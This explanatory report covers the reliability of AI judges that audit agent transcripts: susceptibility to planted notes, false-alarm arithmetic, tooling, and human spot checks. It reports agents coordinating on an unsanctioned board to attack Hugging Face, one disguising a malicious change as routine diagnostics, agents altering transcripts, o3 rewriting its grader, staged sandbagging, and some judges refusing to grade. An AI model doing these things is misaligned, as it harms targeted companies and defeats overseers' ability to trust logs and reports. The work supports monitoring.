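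The one-line instruction prevented the most errors, but it also prevented more than half of the corrections. It still helps overall. Suppose a judge is right on 75 runs out of 100 and every note contradicts it. With no defence, the judge loses 13.5 correct verdicts and fixes 7.5 wrong ones, for a net loss of six. With the instruction, it loses about four and fixes three. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

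Asking for evidence barely helped. This makes sense if the main failure is over-trust, because the judge of the customer records had plenty of evidence to cite but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Brown and colleagues argue against hiding all earlier opinions from the judge, because about a third of the corrections came from a better investigation prompted by the note. In one case, a website blocked a page the judge needed. Without a note, the judge assumed the agent's claim about the page was true, but with one, it found an archived copy and saw that the claim was false.

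A developer could get some of this benefit without the risk by having the judge rule first and then comparing its verdict with the note. If the two disagree, a person or a fresh judge could examine the disputed requirement. Brown and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

### An investigation too large to read

In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI agents that did most of the reading were swayed by the transcripts, even though nobody had planted a note in them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent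 six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. *TRAIL*'s annotators needed at least half an hour per transcript, so reading all 1,300 at that speed would take at least 650 hours. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours. They therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is around $300 per transcript, though the total also covers the analysis of the messages.

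The researchers ran 12 sweeps over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face. In each sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read one context window of a transcript at a time, listed the relevant entries, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, searched the transcripts around them, and wrote up their conclusions.

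These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which took a long time to read, and the researchers had too little time to make much use of the results from three of the 12 sweeps.

The researchers found several kinds of error in the agents' work:

- While preparing an early figure, an agent missed a large amount of data, and the researchers didn't notice for some time.
- Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that it had made up.
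- GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it.

The last of these errors is the closest to over-trust. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and described the change as routine diagnostics. The reviewing agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The attacker had approval from other agents on the message board, which were taking part in the same attack. Because of that approval, a second reviewing agent, asked to look again, thought the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

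The researchers warn that their impressions may be too charitable to the agents as a result, and may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. They also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for the analysis. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have detected any. They found that agents had altered some transcripts, so the logs are not always accurate.

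The researchers tried to check the analysis by hand, but messages and reasoning were hard to understand without a lot of surrounding context, and they often had to accept the agents' claims unchecked. They believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. The rough arithmetic on reading time supports them, since it shows that three people could not have read everything and reached their own conclusions, but it doesn't show that the agents' conclusions were right.

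### Good detection can still mean many false alarms

The investigation had no answer key, so it can't show how often its agents were right. Hall and Thompson (2026) addressed that question in October in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* by rerunning an earlier METR test on transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. They used two of the original models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

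With the threshold set so that a judge wrongly flagged 5% of clean transcripts, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking (attempts to cheat on a task's scoring) and around 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that it always got full marks, and every judge flagged it. METR had staged most of the sandbagging, typically by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing those instructions from its recorded reasoning, so the results may not carry over to sandbagging that nobody asked for.

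Hall and Thompson don't mention search tools in describing their setup, so there is no basis for attributing their results to search. The results are best read as a measure of how well current models recognise misbehaviour in a transcript, which an agentic judge also has to do once it has found the right passage.

A 5% false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra review work when misbehaviour is rare. If 1% of 10,000 runs contained sandbagging, the judge would catch 80 of the 100 bad runs, miss the other 20, and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. A reviewer would have to check 575 flagged runs, only 14% of them bad.

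The same judge can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If f is the share of runs it flags, the share that are really bad is about

p = (f − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

With 575 flags in 10,000 runs, f is 0.0575 and p is 1%, which is correct. Hall and Thompson therefore find the judges extremely useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is, but not good enough when someone needs to catch nearly every case. The estimate depends on knowing the error rates precisely. If the true false-alarm rate on these runs were 4.5%, the same 575 flags would mean that about 1.7% of runs were bad.

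Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to judge the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept close to METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable. A refusal leaves the run without a verdict, so a harness that records it as "no violation" would clear the runs whose contents led the judge to refuse.

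*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes a failure in which the judge starts to carry out the task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript. The guide recommends telling the judge plainly that its job is to grade, and marking where the transcript begins and ends.

### Checking the evidence behind a verdict

The guide also recommends making the judge explain its reasoning before it gives a grade and cite the relevant part of the transcript, for example by line number, because judges sometimes report content that isn't there. A program can confirm that a cited step exists, but it usually can't tell whether the step supports the verdict. The judge of the customer records cited the database accurately, but its citations supported the opposite verdict. A person checking a verdict should therefore read the cited steps and decide what they show before looking at the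 verdict itself.

Citations also don't show what the judge failed to look for. A reviewer can see that only in the search path, the saved list of requests and results. In the salary example, the shorter path has no query to the real tables, and a reviewer could notice this without knowing the right answer. Brown and colleagues found the judge's errors by comparing its search paths with and without the note. A developer can do the same with runs whose outcome is already known, by adding a false note to the prompt and counting how many verdicts change.

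Inspect Scout is an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* explains, step by step, how to use it. Scout stores transcripts in a database and runs scanners over them, which can be simple text searches or model judges. It prompts model judges to explain their answers and cite messages, and retries if an answer doesn't fit the required format. Scout can also compare the results with human labels.

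*Transect*, from AISI and Meridian Labs, builds on Scout for very long runs. It places the agent's activities, token use and outside messages on one timeline. A reader can go from any label to the steps behind it. It also keeps the judge's prompts, inputs and responses, so someone else can re-examine the result without paying for new model calls.

The accompanying paper applies Transect to an agent that used almost 13 million tokens, most of them through sub-agents, to write a machine-learning paper. Some labels depend on the agent's own account of its plans. By default, Transect labels a sub-agent by the instructions it received, so a sub-agent told to survey the literature is labeled as doing so even if it spent the whole run fixing code. An experimental setting also shows the judge some of what the sub-agent did.

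### Repeated runs and human samples

For the paper-writing agent, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for 474 outputs (82%). The other 106 are good candidates for human review. Disagreements were concentrated in vague categories such as "reflecting" and "evidence interpretation".

Agreement between repeated verdicts doesn't show that a label is right. In one of Brown and colleagues' web-research tasks, an agent's answer cited a page in a footnote without linking to it. Without a note, the judge passed the answer all three times. With a note, it failed the answer all three times on the same evidence. A developer who saw only the second set of verdicts would see no disagreement.

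Transect can also send labels with low confidence or low agreement, plus a random 5% sample, to a second model call for verification. It changes a label only if the verifier is at least 60% confident. By default, the verifier is the same model that gave the original label, so it is likely to misread the same things, but a developer can choose a different model.

Only an independent record can show whether a judge is right. The METR and Redwood researchers had one for part of their work. To learn how complete their transcripts were, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and had an agent search for the step that produced each one. It found the exact step for 93 and a likely author for six more. They also checked their reconstructed timestamps against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They could not check their accounts of what the agents were thinking in this way, because there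 was no independent record of that.

For most criteria, people have to provide the outside answer. *Seven simple steps* recommends sampling from every category of verdict, with extra attention to uncertain cases, and hiding the judge's answers from the people who label the sample. Several people should label anything subjective. The sample should also include runs in which the judge found nothing, since its misses can only be found there.

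The size of that last group sets a limit on what it can show. If a reviewer checks n randomly chosen runs that the judge cleared and finds no violations, the share of cleared runs with a violation could, at 95% confidence, still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 50 cleared runs that Caldwell and colleagues' expert checked in *ScopeBench*, this comes to 5.8%. To bring it below 1%, a reviewer would have to check about 300 runs and find nothing. At half an hour each, that would take 150 hours, and someone would need to do it again after changing the judge's model, because *Seven simple steps* advises that the same prompt can work differently with a new one.
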